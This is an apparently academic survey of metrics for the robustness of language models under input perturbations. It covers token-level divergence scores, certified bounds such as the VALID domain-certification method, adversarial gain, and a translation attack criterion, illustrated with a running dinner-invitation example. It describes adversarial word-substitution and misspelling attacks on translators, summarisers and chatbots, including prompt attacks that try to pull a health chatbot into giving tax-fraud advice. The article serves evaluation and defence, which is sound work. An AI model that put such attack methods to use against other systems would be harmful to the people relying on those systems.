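Nobody can list all the replies of a real model, so a practical metric has to work token by token. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposes one called R_stab. The calculation starts with the model's greedy reply to the original input x, which serves as the reference. Say it has T tokens. At each position t, the evaluator gives the model x and the first t − 1 tokens of the reference and records the probabilities of every possible next token. The evaluator then repeats this with the altered input x' and the same reference tokens, even if the model would have written something else. The JS divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over positions, is

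D(x, x') = (1/T) × Σₜ JS(pₜ(· | x), pₜ(· | x')).

The evaluator looks for the altered input that makes D largest among all those within a set distance ε of x, subtracts that largest value from 1, and averages over original inputs:

R_stab = average over x of [1 − max D(x, x')].

A score of 1 means that no permitted change to the input affects the probabilities along the reference, and a score of 0 means that those probabilities change completely. The distance between inputs can be either the number of token edits, with limits of about 1 to 10, or the distance between numerical representations of their meaning.

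Maloyan argues that existing metrics don't account for text being made of discrete tokens that models write one at a time. He uses the same reference tokens for both inputs because two replies that begin differently will also have different probabilities later on, which would mix the effect of the input with the effect of the model's own earlier words. He prefers JS to KL because JS is always finite and has a maximum of 1 bit. He also wants a finer measure than whether the output text changed, because the probabilities can change a lot before the text does.

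He also says that the score depends on the protocol. Sampling the reference or taking it from a dataset, instead of decoding it greedily, can give a different score, so comparisons between models need one fixed procedure. Swapping x and x' also generally changes D, because the reference then comes from the other input. He considers this appropriate because the aim is to measure departure from the model's behaviour on the original input. A developer who wants a symmetric score can average the two directions.

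Some of the metric's properties follow directly from its definition. Maloyan shows that strengthening a model's defence never lowers the score, but he defines a stronger defence as one that lowers the worst divergence for every input, and he presents the result as a consistency check. Similarly, if D never exceeds L times the distance between the inputs, R_stab is at least 1 − Lε. The proof is only a substitution, but the bound gives developers a reason to aim for a small L.

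The metric also ranks the dinner perturbations in the wrong order. Suppose the first word of each reply determines the rest. The greedy reference is "Yes, I'm free", which has five tokens. At the first token, the JS divergence is 0.245 bits for perturbation A and 0.077 for B. At the other four it is 0, because the continuation is certain after "Yes". Averaging over the five tokens gives 0.049 for A and 0.015 for B, and subtracting these from 1 gives scores of 0.951 and 0.985. A is harmless, yet it scores lower than B, which cuts the chance of acceptance by 18 percentage points. In a qualitative comparison of metrics, Maloyan rates R_stab high on invariance to inessential changes. That rating is hard to reconcile with a metric that penalises replacing "Yes, I'm free" with "Sure, Friday works".

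### An experiment on text that stays the same

Maloyan tested the metric on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, with 20 prompts and five small changes to each, which inserted words, reordered words or altered punctuation. He compared an approximate R_stab with the share of altered prompts for which the model's greedy reply stayed the same. R_stab averaged 0.115 and ranged from 0.005 to 0.540, while the reply stayed the same for 5% of the altered prompts. This agrees with Maloyan's expectation that R_stab would be at least as high as the share of unchanged replies, though he notes that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

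The figure of 0.115 is probably an artefact, since it would mean that moving a comma almost completely changes what the model is likely to write. The model was available only through an online service that returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, and Maloyan could not make the model follow the reference. He instead compared two independently written replies position by position. If one reply begins "Here are" and the other "Sure, here are", every later position compares probabilities that follow different words, which the shared reference was supposed to prevent. The divergence will then be high even if the two replies go on to give the same advice.

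The comparison also provides little evidence about decisions. A reply counted as unchanged only if its text was identical, so even a synonym counted as a change, and nobody judged whether any of the other 95% of replies differed in meaning. A better test would compute R_stab properly on a model with public weights, then check whether low scores go with changed recommendations or changed facts. Maloyan points out that trying every nearby input takes a lot of computation, even with public weights. In his main experiments, he instead reports the share of attacks that fail, and he acknowledges that using this share in place of R_stab would need its own evidence.

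### Where the guarantee breaks down

Computing R_stab exactly would remove the problems with the experiment, but a high score would still not guarantee a small change in meaning. The guarantee derived above applies to distributions over whole replies. It does not apply to R_stab, because R_stab averages over tokens and follows a single sequence of them, and either choice alone is enough to rule it out.

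Averaging can hide a large shift at a single position. Suppose that a model's 100-token reply about a medicine includes the words "is not safe for children". The probability of "not" is 0.99 with the original question and 0.01 with the altered one, where "safe" follows "is" almost every time. The JS divergence at that position is 0.92 bits, close to the maximum. If the other 99 positions are unaffected, the average is 0.009 and the score is 0.991. The later positions will often be unaffected, because the evaluator supplies the word "not" and the model continues from there. The KL divergence over whole replies, by contrast, would be very large, at about 4.5 nats.

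Following a single path can hide a change completely. Suppose a model begins its reply to the dinner invitation with "Yes" 60% of the time and with "Well" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it always accepts. After "Well" it accepts if the question is typed correctly and declines if the question contains a typing error. The greedy reference starts with "Yes", and the probabilities at every position along it are the same with and without the typing error. The score is therefore exactly 1, although the error has reduced the chance of acceptance from 100% to 60%.

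Maloyan notes that Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of a bad output given the KL divergence between full distributions, but that no such limit follows from his token average. He leaves a strict bound based on R_stab as an open problem.

An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can estimate the full divergence instead. It equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies that the model samples for the original input:

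KL(p‖q) = average over y drawn from p of [Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)].

Here pₜ and qₜ are the probabilities of the next token after the first t − 1 tokens of y. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that this method's estimates are correct on average and vary no more between runs than those from the simpler method of averaging log-probability ratios for the sampled replies. The method adds little computation, because a model already computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at every step. The paper compares two models, but the calculation is the same for one model with two inputs. In the example of the two openings, about 40% of the sampled replies would begin with "Well" and so reveal the change.

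Summing the divergence over tokens restores the guarantee but makes it hard to use for long replies. Once the sum reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's bound is 1 and rules nothing out. A 200-token reply reaches that sum at an average of 0.01 nats per token, which harmless differences in word choice could easily produce. The summed divergence is therefore most informative for short replies and very small changes.

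### Certified bounds on output probabilities

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed. Certificates for classifiers usually prove that the prediction stays the same, which is stricter than necessary for text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) discusses this problem for attackers who alter a model's training data. An existing defence divides the data into parts and gives each part one vote. If the winning output leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, an attacker who changes k training examples cannot overturn it. For a language model, this proves that a particular token will stay the same, so any other token counts as harmful, even if it means much the same thing. The paper instead counts a reply as secure if the attacker cannot change it into one from a harmful set chosen in advance.

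Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, apply a similar idea to attacks through the prompt, such as an attempt to use a health-advice chatbot for tax fraud. They compare the model with a distribution of acceptable replies instead of with its own answer to an original input. This is probably the best use of the one-sided guarantee. If the model stays close to a distribution that hardly ever produces forbidden replies, it will hardly ever produce them either. Nobody has to interpret a large divergence as an error.

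KL is too forgiving for this purpose because it is an average. An insult whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.02 has become twenty times as likely, but this can add as little as 0.016 nats. Emde and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any reply. Write L(y | x) for the model's probability of reply y to prompt x, and Ω(y) for its probability under an ideal distribution that never produces a forbidden reply. If the divergence is at most k bits for every prompt, then

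L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × Ω(y)

for every prompt and reply, and the probability of any forbidden reply is 0.

Nobody has the ideal distribution, so Emde and colleagues replace it with a guide, a small language model G that they train only on text from the permitted domain. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence it directly. Their algorithm, VALID, samples a reply of N tokens from the main model and accepts it only if L(y | x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ times G(y). If the reply fails, VALID tries again, up to a total of T attempts, and then declines to answer. An accepted reply satisfies the inequality by construction, and T attempts can multiply its probability by at most T. The combined system M therefore satisfies

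M(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × T × G(y)

for every possible prompt, with no limit on how strange the prompt is.

For example, take a ten-token reply to which the main model gives a probability of 0.1 per token. The guide might give it 0.05 per token if it is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. The main model's probability for the whole reply is then 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times the guide's if the reply is on topic, and 10¹⁰ times if it is off topic. With k = 2 the threshold is 4¹⁰, or about a million, so VALID accepts the on-topic reply and rejects the off-topic one. An attacker can get the off-topic reply accepted only by finding a prompt that makes the main model less likely to write it. With one attempt allowed, the probability that VALID outputs that reply is at most about 10⁻¹⁴.

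Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic replies, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic replies in each test. A single bound for all the off-topic replies in the test set is a stricter requirement. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a single bound of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. These losses come from the same weakness as the false alarm under perturbation A, which is that a large ratio may mean only that a good answer uses words to which the guide assigns low probability.

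The bound also applies to each reply separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a company handling ten requests a second, and willing to accept one off-topic reply a year, should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. But the same advice on tax fraud can be worded in many ways. If a million wordings each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, their total probability would be 0.001, and the company would send one such reply every 100 seconds on average. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden replies would solve this in principle, but Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable because the set of forbidden replies is enormous and hard to describe, and their single bound covers a finite sample of that set.

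Because the guide does not see the prompt, it also cannot check whether a response fits the question. A tax chatbot with this protection might answer "once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that is a sensible answer to a question about filing taxes. Emde and colleagues also expect that a guide would usually fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID therefore offers little protection against a medical chatbot leaving out the "not" in "not safe for children", although it can make it very unlikely that the chatbot explains tax fraud.

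## Failure as a change of meaning out of proportion to the input

Some definitions count a failure when the meaning of a model's reply changes much more than the meaning of the input. The change to the input matters because a very different question may deserve a very different reply. An evaluator can measure how similar in meaning the replies to the original and altered inputs are, since a divergence between token probabilities does not separate a change of meaning from a change of wording.

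### The 2017 dialogue experiment

Henderson and colleagues tried this in 2017. They wrote 20 messages about films and 20 about politics. For each message, a script made 1,000 versions with one character added, removed or replaced, and the researchers wrote six paraphrases by hand. They then compared the replies to the altered messages with the replies to the originals, using two dialogue models trained on Reddit conversations, one about films and the other about politics.

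They measured similarity in three ways. One used word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that have similar uses. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The other two were neural networks, an LSTM and a CNN, that rate the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. Each cell in the table gives the average similarity between messages, then between replies.

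| | Cosine (0 to 1) | LSTM (1 to 5) | CNN (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, character edits | 0.93, 0.67 | 2.88, 2.06 | 4.52, 2.75 |
| Films, paraphrases | 0.84, 0.64 | 2.68, 1.87 | 3.97, 2.61 |
| Politics, character edits | 0.94, 0.75 | 2.99, 2.38 | 4.56, 3.30 |
| Politics, paraphrases | 0.85, 0.77 | 2.35, 2.52 | 3.86, 3.39 |

Henderson and colleagues conclude that misspelling or paraphrasing a message can significantly change the meaning of the reply, even though the altered messages stay closer to the originals than the replies do. The messages are closer in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is the LSTM's similarity rating of the political paraphrases, where the messages differ more than the replies. The LSTM's ratings are hard to trust, because it scores the similarity of messages that differ by a single character below 3 out of 5.

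In one example, a user writes "Inside Out is really funny" and the model agrees that it was hilarious. When the user drops the second "i" from "Inside", the model replies that it didn't really find the film funny. The model wrote neither reply. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues explain in *Associated Links*, the paper's online supplement, that the system chooses among stored Reddit comments. It uses word vectors to find the ten comments whose earlier conversation best matches the message, then returns the one to which a neural network called VHRED assigns the highest probability. A misspelled word probably has no vector, so the search ignores it and finds comments from other conversations, by people with other opinions. The experiment therefore reveals more about the search than about models that compose their own replies.

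The exact system is also uncertain. The supplement presents its procedure as identical to that of an earlier chatbot, but *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes that chatbot differently. In that paper, the film model chose among 20 comments instead of ten, and the politics model used a separate ranking system trained on human ratings.

Neither the paper nor the supplement describes comparing two replies to the same message. If the system always returns the same comment to a given message, the similarity between those replies is 1 and the edits caused all the differences. But VHRED only approximates the likelihoods, and if the approximation involves random draws, some replies could have changed without any edit. The similarity between replies to unrelated messages would be useful too, because two comments about different films might reach 0.67 just by sharing common words.

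### Adversarial gain

In their 2018 paper, Henderson and colleagues made the comparison into a definition. The *adversarial gain* of an altered input x' is the distance between the two outputs divided by the distance between the two inputs:

β = D_out(φ_out(f(x)), φ_out(f(x'))) / D_in(φ_in(x), φ_in(x')).

The functions φ turn the texts into features that a program can compare, such as vectors, and the functions D measure distance. The model's overall gain is an upper bound on this ratio over all inputs, although the inequality is printed in the opposite direction in the paper.

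The idea comes from control theory, where engineers want a small disturbance to a machine's input to have only a small effect on its output. They measure the difference between two signals by squaring it, adding up the squares over time and taking the square root. A system has an incremental gain of at most γ if, for every pair of input signals u₁ and u₂ with outputs y₁ and y₂,

‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ γ × ‖u₁ − u₂‖.

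Henderson and colleagues ask for the same proportionality from a language model, so their definition needs no fixed limit on the change to the input. An attacker can rewrite a whole sentence, but the output must then change a great deal for the gain to be high. The definition covers both classifiers and text generators. It needs no correct answer, but Henderson and colleagues suggest also reporting accuracy when there is one.

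The definition depends on how distance is measured, as they acknowledge. Their main measure was 1 minus the cosine similarity of vectors from InferSent, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector. For a classifier's output, they used either the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the label probabilities or a value of 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. They also tried measuring input distance by the number of words the attack added or changed. For dialogue, they suggest comparing the sentiment of the messages with that of the replies.

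They say that a high gain does not necessarily indicate a mistake, so they needed a baseline for how much gain is unusual. They randomly drew two separate batches of ordinary inputs, paired inputs across the batches, and calculated the same ratio for each pair. They estimated the average by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the sample to see how much the average varies. They consider a mistake more likely when an altered input has a higher gain than this baseline.

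They tested the definition on two existing attacks: Seq2Sick, used on a system that writes headlines for news sentences, and an attack that changes single words in film reviews. For the reviews, they dropped the attack's rule that replacement words must be similar to the originals, because the attack produced only 95 examples with that rule in place. The table gives average gains with confidence intervals.

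| Task | Input distance | Output distance | Ordinary pairs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | InferSent | InferSent | 2.17 (2.14 to 2.20) | 134.62 (102.31 to 163.05) |
| Sentiment | InferSent | JS divergence | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91) | 13.75 (−1.93 to 25.32) |
| Sentiment | InferSent | Label change | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.27) | 22.6 (−3.96 to 42.5) |
| Sentiment | Words changed | Label change | 0.018 (0.016 to 0.019) | 0.241 (0.227 to 0.255) |
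| Sentiment | Words changed | JS divergence | 0.008 (0.007 to 0.008) | 0.121 (0.115 to 0.127) |

Taken at face value, the attack multiplied the average gain by about 62 for summaries and by 13 to 19 for sentiment, but the individual examples are less convincing.

In one example, the input introduced a list of the leading scorers in the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, after the third-round games. The attack replaced "games" with "periods", which put the new input at an InferSent distance of 0.05 from the old one. The summary changed from "games standings" to "Scorers after third-round period", a distance of 0.5. The paper gives a gain of 9.5, more than four times the baseline, which would make a mistake likely. But the new summary is better than the old one because it mentions the scorers. Henderson and colleagues use this example to show that a model can still be correct when its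 new output shares no words with the old one.

The other example has a gain of 4,693.82. In the input, the Palestinian prime minister, Ismail Haniya, said his "hamas-led" government was still working to secure the release of a captured Israeli soldier. The attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel", and the summary changed from "hamas pm insists on release of soldier" to "haniya insists gaza truce efforts continue". The input doesn't mention a truce, so this is probably a real error. But the size of the gain is meaningless. The InferSent distance between the two inputs was 0.00, and Henderson and colleagues had added 0.0001 to every denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the gain is the output distance, about 0.47, divided by 0.0001. If they had added 0.001 instead, the gain would have been about 469.

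### Problems with dividing by the input distance

A few examples like the one about Haniya can determine the average. If fewer than 3% of the attacks had a gain of about 4,694 and the rest had a gain of 3.6, the average would be 134.62. So the result for summaries may mostly reflect how often InferSent failed to detect the change to the input. A median would have been more informative. An attacker trying to maximise the gain also has a reason to look for edits the encoder can't detect, rather than edits that do the most damage to the output.

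The sentiment results show the same instability. Two of the confidence intervals extend below zero, which is impossible for a ratio of distances. They were probably computed with a common bootstrap method that mirrors the resampled averages around the estimate, which can produce impossible values when a few huge gains dominate. Both intervals also include the baseline, so those two tests don't clearly show that the attack raised the gain. Counting changed words gives narrow intervals, because an altered input always differs from the original by at least one word.

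Even an accurate encoder would not make the ratio work for a model that samples its replies. In the dinner example, the model accepts in 70% of its replies to the original question, so two sampled replies give opposite answers 42% of the time. Suppose that an acceptance and a refusal are 0.5 apart and that two replies that agree are 0 apart. If the user repeats the question, the average output distance is 0.21 and the input distance is 0, so the gain is infinite, or 2,100 with the added constant. The definition excludes identical inputs, but adding a space to the question would have almost the same effect. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) measures this kind of variation by collecting 100 replies to each prompt from each of four OpenAI models, and repeated sampling like this could serve as a baseline.

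The baseline in the 2018 paper has a different problem because it compares unrelated sentences. The output distances all have a maximum, so the ratio must be fairly small when the inputs are far apart. Attacked inputs are close to their originals, so their ratios can be much larger even if the attack does little. For example, the baseline for label changes per changed word is 0.018. An attack that changed one word and flipped the label once in every fifty attempts would exceed that baseline, with a gain of 0.020. A fairer comparison would use random, harmless edits of about the same size as the attacker's.

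The 2017 results show how much the denominator matters. For the film model, the average reply distance was 0.33 after character edits and 0.36 after paraphrases, but the average input distances were 0.07 and 0.16. Dividing the average reply distance by the average input distance gives about 4.7 for character edits and 2.3 for paraphrases, so character edits appear twice as harmful although they changed the replies slightly less. This may be right if people expect a system to ignore typing errors more than paraphrases. But the comparison is fair only if an input distance of 0.16 justifies about twice as much change in the reply as a distance of 0.07, and nobody has shown that it does.

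Some of the input distances are wrong. In another summary example, the attack replaced seven words of a sentence about South Korea's handball team with "beef". A reader would find the result close to nonsense, but its InferSent distance from the original was only 0.15.

In the dinner example, a better encoder would solve only one of two problems. Suppose the evaluator compares greedy replies and both typing errors have an input distance of 0.05. Perturbation A changes the reply from "Yes, I'm free" to "Sure, Friday works". If the encoder puts those replies 0.1 apart, the gain is 2, a false alarm that a better encoder could remove. Perturbation B leaves the greedy reply unchanged, so the gain is 0 with any encoder. Comparing single replies therefore misses the fall in the chance of acceptance from 0.70 to 0.52.

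### Michel and colleagues' criterion for translation

Michel and colleagues proposed that an attack on a translator should preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of the translation. They wanted to rule out attacks such as replacing "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly", because the translation should change in that case.

Write x for the source sentence, x' for the altered one, y for a reference translation by a person, and ŷ and ŷ' for the model's translations of x and x'. The evaluator measures the similarity between the two source sentences, s_src(x, x'), and the proportion of the translation's similarity to the reference that the attack removes:

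d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, ŷ) − s_tgt(y, ŷ')] / s_tgt(y, ŷ).

If the translation stays as close to the reference or gets closer, d_tgt is 0. The attack succeeds if

S = s_src + d_tgt > 1.

Suppose that the source sentences have a similarity of 0.9 and that the translation's similarity to the reference falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3. Then S = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the attack succeeds. It removed 10% of the source's meaning and 50% of the translation's.

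When the source sentences are not identical, S exceeds 1 exactly when d_tgt divided by 1 − s_src exceeds 1. The criterion is therefore a kind of gain with a fixed threshold. Unlike this ratio, S can't exceed 2, so a tiny change to the source can't dominate an average. Small edits can still pass the threshold very easily, since with an s_src of 0.999, a d_tgt of 0.002 is enough. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting s_src and d_tgt separately, and adding them only if someone needs a single number.

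Unlike adversarial gain, d_tgt measures only changes for the worse. If an altered sentence gets a better translation, as the Bundesliga input got a better summary, the criterion doesn't count the change as damage.

### Human ratings and attack results

The criterion works with any similarity measure, so Michel and colleagues tested three automatic ones against human ratings. They used 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English reference translations and model outputs. Two people scored each pair from 0 (a completely different meaning, or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (essentially the same meaning in two well-formed sentences), and a third settled any disagreements. The table gives each measure's correlation with the human scores.

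| | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

Michel and colleagues chose chrF, which compares short runs of characters, for the attacks. It correlated better with human ratings than METEOR did, though the difference was statistically significant in French but not in English. chrF is still a rough substitute for human ratings, since a correlation of 0.497 accounts for about a quarter of their variation.

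They attacked translators from French, German and Czech into English, replacing three words in each sentence. To choose a replacement, the attack calculated which word would most increase the chance of a wrong next word, given a correct translation so far. They compared three rules for the replacements. The unconstrained attack could use any word in the vocabulary, while kNN could use only the ten words whose vectors were nearest to the original word's. CharSwap swapped letters inside the word to make a misspelling that the model had not seen. For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), these rules changed "Pourquoi" to "construisant" ("building"), "interrogez" ("interrogate") and "Puorquoi", respectively. The results below are for a French–English LSTM model that works with whole words.

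| Attack | Source similarity | Loss of target similarity | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| kNN | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| CharSwap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unconstrained attack does the most damage to the translation, but it damages the source about as much. Across twelve combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary, CharSwap always scored between 1.03 and 1.10. The unconstrained attack scored above 1 only once, at 1.005, and kNN never did.

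Measuring similarity with chrF probably favored CharSwap, because swapping two letters leaves most runs of characters intact and the misspelled sentence still scores high. Under METEOR, the kNN sentences had higher source similarity than the CharSwap ones for German and Czech. chrF also correlated least with human ratings for CharSwap, at 0.383, against about 0.6 for the other attacks. The ranking is plausible, since most readers would agree that "Puorquoi" is closer to "Pourquoi" than "interrogez" is, but the exact margins mean little.

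One of the paper's failed attacks shows how both halves of the score can be misleading. CharSwap changed "C'était en Juillet 1969." to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969.", which a French reader would easily understand, but the source similarity was only 0.54. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969.", which leaves out a key fact, the month. Yet chrF measured no loss of similarity to the reference, "This is from July, 1969.", perhaps because the broken translation also contains "This is". The attack therefore scored 0.54 and counted as a failure.

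Michel and colleagues found further support for preserving the source's meaning when they trained the LSTM model on altered sentences paired with the original reference translations. With CharSwap sentences alone, the damage from CharSwap attacks on French fell from 23.6% to 15.7%, while the chrF score on ordinary test sentences hardly changed (from 55.7 to 55.6). With unconstrained sentences, the damage rose to 25.7% and the test score fell to 53.4. They attribute the lower test score to references that were no longer correct translations of the altered sentences.

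### What is lost without a reference

If x and x' mean the same thing, the reference translation is correct for both, so if the output for x' is further from the reference than the output for x, the translation has become worse. Dialogue datasets contain recorded replies, but a recorded reply is only one of several good ones, so a reply further from it isn't necessarily worse.

The dinner example shows what happens if an evaluator uses one anyway. Assume a perfect judge of meaning who gives two replies a similarity of 1 if both accept or both decline, and 0 otherwise. The average similarity to the reference "Yes, I'm free" is then the probability of accepting, which is 0.70 for the original, 0.70 under perturbation A and 0.52 under perturbation B. Suppose the source similarity is 0.95 for both perturbations, which are typing errors. A loses no similarity to the reference, so S is 0.95. B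 loses a fraction 0.18/0.70 = 0.26 of it, so S is 1.21. The criterion correctly separates A, which is harmless, from B, which is harmful.

Now suppose the person who answered this message in the dataset happened to be busy, so the reference is "No, I'm busy". Under B, the average similarity to the reference rises from 0.30 to 0.48. This is an improvement under the criterion, so S is 0.95 and B no longer counts as an attack, even though the model behaves the same with either reference.

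The evaluator could drop the recorded reply and use the model's original output as the reference. That output's similarity to itself is 1, so the loss becomes 1 − s(ŷ, ŷ'), and S exceeds 1 whenever the outputs are less similar than the inputs. This criterion is adversarial gain with a threshold of 1. It has the same problem as in the Bundesliga summary, because any change of meaning counts as damage, including a change from a bad reply to a good one. It also assumes that the reply should stay the same.

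By this version of the criterion, the attacks in the 2017 experiment succeeded on average. With cosine similarity, S is 1.26 for character edits to film messages and 1.08 for paraphrases of political ones. But using the LSTM's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, lowers S for the political paraphrases to 0.96, so whether they count as successful depends on which similarity model the evaluator trusts.

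### Later scores for sensitivity to prompts

Several recent papers score changes in meaning without dividing by the input distance, mostly to measure how sensitive a model is to wording rather than to judge individual attacks. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) takes an approach close to Michel and colleagues', measuring the relative fall in ROUGE-L against a reference. It also compares the outputs for the clean and altered prompts using BERTScore, which is based on a neural network's representations of their words. Reporting both is useful because a large change between outputs may be harmless rewording if the score against the reference doesn't fall.

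*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) poses each question to models under two role framings and measures the cosine distance between the replies. The models' average distances all fell between 0.158 and 0.210, so the paper divides them by the group's 95th percentile, 0.199, and caps the result at 1. This avoids tiny denominators, but it makes each model's score depend on which other models were tested. For this reason, the paper recommends using a fixed maximum in the next version.

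Other papers control the input distance instead of dividing by it. Maloyan limits paraphrases to a cosine distance of 0.05 to 0.2, but warns that encoders disagree about how close texts are, especially in specialised fields. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) groups prompt variants by their distance from the original and averages the changes in score within each group. Because this compares variants at similar distances, it would also suit adversarial gain, although the paper scores whether code is correct, not what a reply means. *SALMAN* (2025) stays closer to the original ratio. It compares distances between a model's representations of its inputs with distances between its representations of the outputs, and needs no specially altered inputs.

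A better ratio would still ignore the direction of the change. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied a ratio inside two language models that answered multiple-choice questions. They divided how far a rewritten question moved the model's internal state at a later layer by how far it moved the state at an earlier layer, with a small constant added to the denominator. This ratio, the gain, together with the size of the earlier movement and the model's original margin in favour of the correct answer, predicted which rewrites would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

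But they also proved that changes with the same gain can have opposite effects. The later movement has a part along the direction of the earlier one and a part at right angles to it. If the part along it is 1 + q times the original movement and the part at right angles is ρ times as long as that movement, then, leaving out the constant,

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ².

With q = −0.4 and ρ = 0.8, the gain is 1. Reversing the part at right angles doesn't change the gain, but it can push the model towards the correct answer instead of away from it. In the experiments on Qwen, swapping this direction could change the model's behaviour while the gain stayed the same. The questions had an answer key, which showed which changes were harmful. An evaluator who knows only that two replies to a dinner invitation are 0.4 apart can't tell whether the model added a time or declined.

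Two successors deal with the randomness of sampling. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) removes it by decoding greedily. Its score is the share of paraphrases that receive the most common answer, averaged over questions. With the original dinner question and its two perturbations as the paraphrases, the score is 2/3 if answers must match word for word and 1 if they need only match in meaning. Matching by meaning removes the false alarm for A, but the score still misses B because B's greedy reply doesn't change.

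Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, keep the sampling and separate its effect from the effect of wording. They draw several replies to each of several paraphrases, turn the replies into vectors and measure the total variance. This splits into the variance between the average replies to different paraphrases, U_e, and the average variance among replies to the same paraphrase, U_a. Their prompt sensitivity ratio is

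ρ = (U_e + ε) / (U_e + U_a + 2ε),

where ε is 0.0001. A model that gives varied replies regardless of wording should therefore have a ratio near 0, not an infinite gain. They prefer vectors to fixed classes of meaning because replies can be partly similar. The constant has one odd effect, which is that a model with exactly the same reply to everything scores 0.5.

Suppose each vector is reduced to a single number, 1 for accepting the invitation and 0 for declining. Perturbation A leaves the average unchanged, so the ratio is almost 0. Perturbation B lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.52, which gives a U_e of 0.008, a U_a of 0.230 and a ratio of about 0.03. Unlike the measures that compare one greedy reply with another, the ratio detects B but not A.

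Estimating the ratio takes a fair number of replies. With four paraphrases and three replies to each, one of the arrangements that Cox and colleagues test, a model whose replies don't depend on wording at all would score about 0.27 unless the evaluator corrects for the small sample, because the averages of three random replies differ by chance. The ratio also measures the share of the variation that comes from wording, not the size of the change. If the chance of acceptance fell from 1.00 to 0.82 instead of from 0.70 to 0.52, the drop would still be 18 percentage points, but the ratio would be about 0.10, three times as high.

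## Failure as a detectable shift in the distribution of meanings

If a model samples its replies, comparing one reply to each version of a question gives only weak evidence that the alteration had an effect. In the dinner example, the model accepts the original invitation and refuses the misspelled one 21% of the time if the typing error has no effect, and 34% of the time under perturbation B.

Some researchers instead draw many replies to both the original and the altered input, then test whether the two sets differ in meaning by more than chance would explain. On this view, an altered input causes a failure if it produces a detectable shift in the distribution of meanings. The evaluator doesn't need a reference reply, access to the model's probabilities or a measure of distance between the inputs. The variation among replies to the original input provides the baseline that the 2017 dialogue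 experiment lacked.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) turn this idea into a statistical test called distribution-based perturbation analysis. The null hypothesis is that the model's output distribution is the same for the original input x and the altered input x'.

The evaluator samples k replies to each input: y₁ to yₖ for x, and y'₁ to y'ₖ for x'. A function s gives the similarity in meaning of any two replies. The evaluator applies it to every pair within the original set, and to every pair with one reply from each set:

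P₀ = {s(yᵢ, yⱼ) : i < j} and P₁ = {s(yᵢ, y'ⱼ) : all i and j}.

P₀ shows how much the replies vary when nothing has changed. If the alteration affects their meaning, P₁ should differ from P₀. The test statistic T is a distance between P₀ and P₁, usually the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For s, Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity of *embeddings*, which are vectors a neural network produces to represent the meaning of a text.

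T is rarely 0 even if the alteration does nothing, because two random samples differ by chance. A permutation test estimates how large T tends to be in that case. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which replies came from which input. A program therefore pools all 2k replies, deals them at random into two new sets of k, and calculates T again. It does this B times and counts the number of shuffles, c, in which T is at least as large as the value first observed. The p-value is

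p = (1 + c) / (1 + B).

A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a T this large, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The shuffles reuse the same replies, so they need no more calls to the model. Rauba and colleagues shuffle whole replies, not similarity scores, because scores that share a reply are correlated.

### The test with four replies to each input

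With k = 4, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two sets of four, so we can go through all of them instead of shuffling at random. Let s be 1 if two replies have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Suppose four of the eight replies say yes and four say no. The table groups the 70 divisions by the number of yes replies in the first set.

| Yes replies in the first set | Divisions | Average similarity within the first set | Average similarity across the sets | JS divergence in bits |
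|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| 3 or 1 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.021 |

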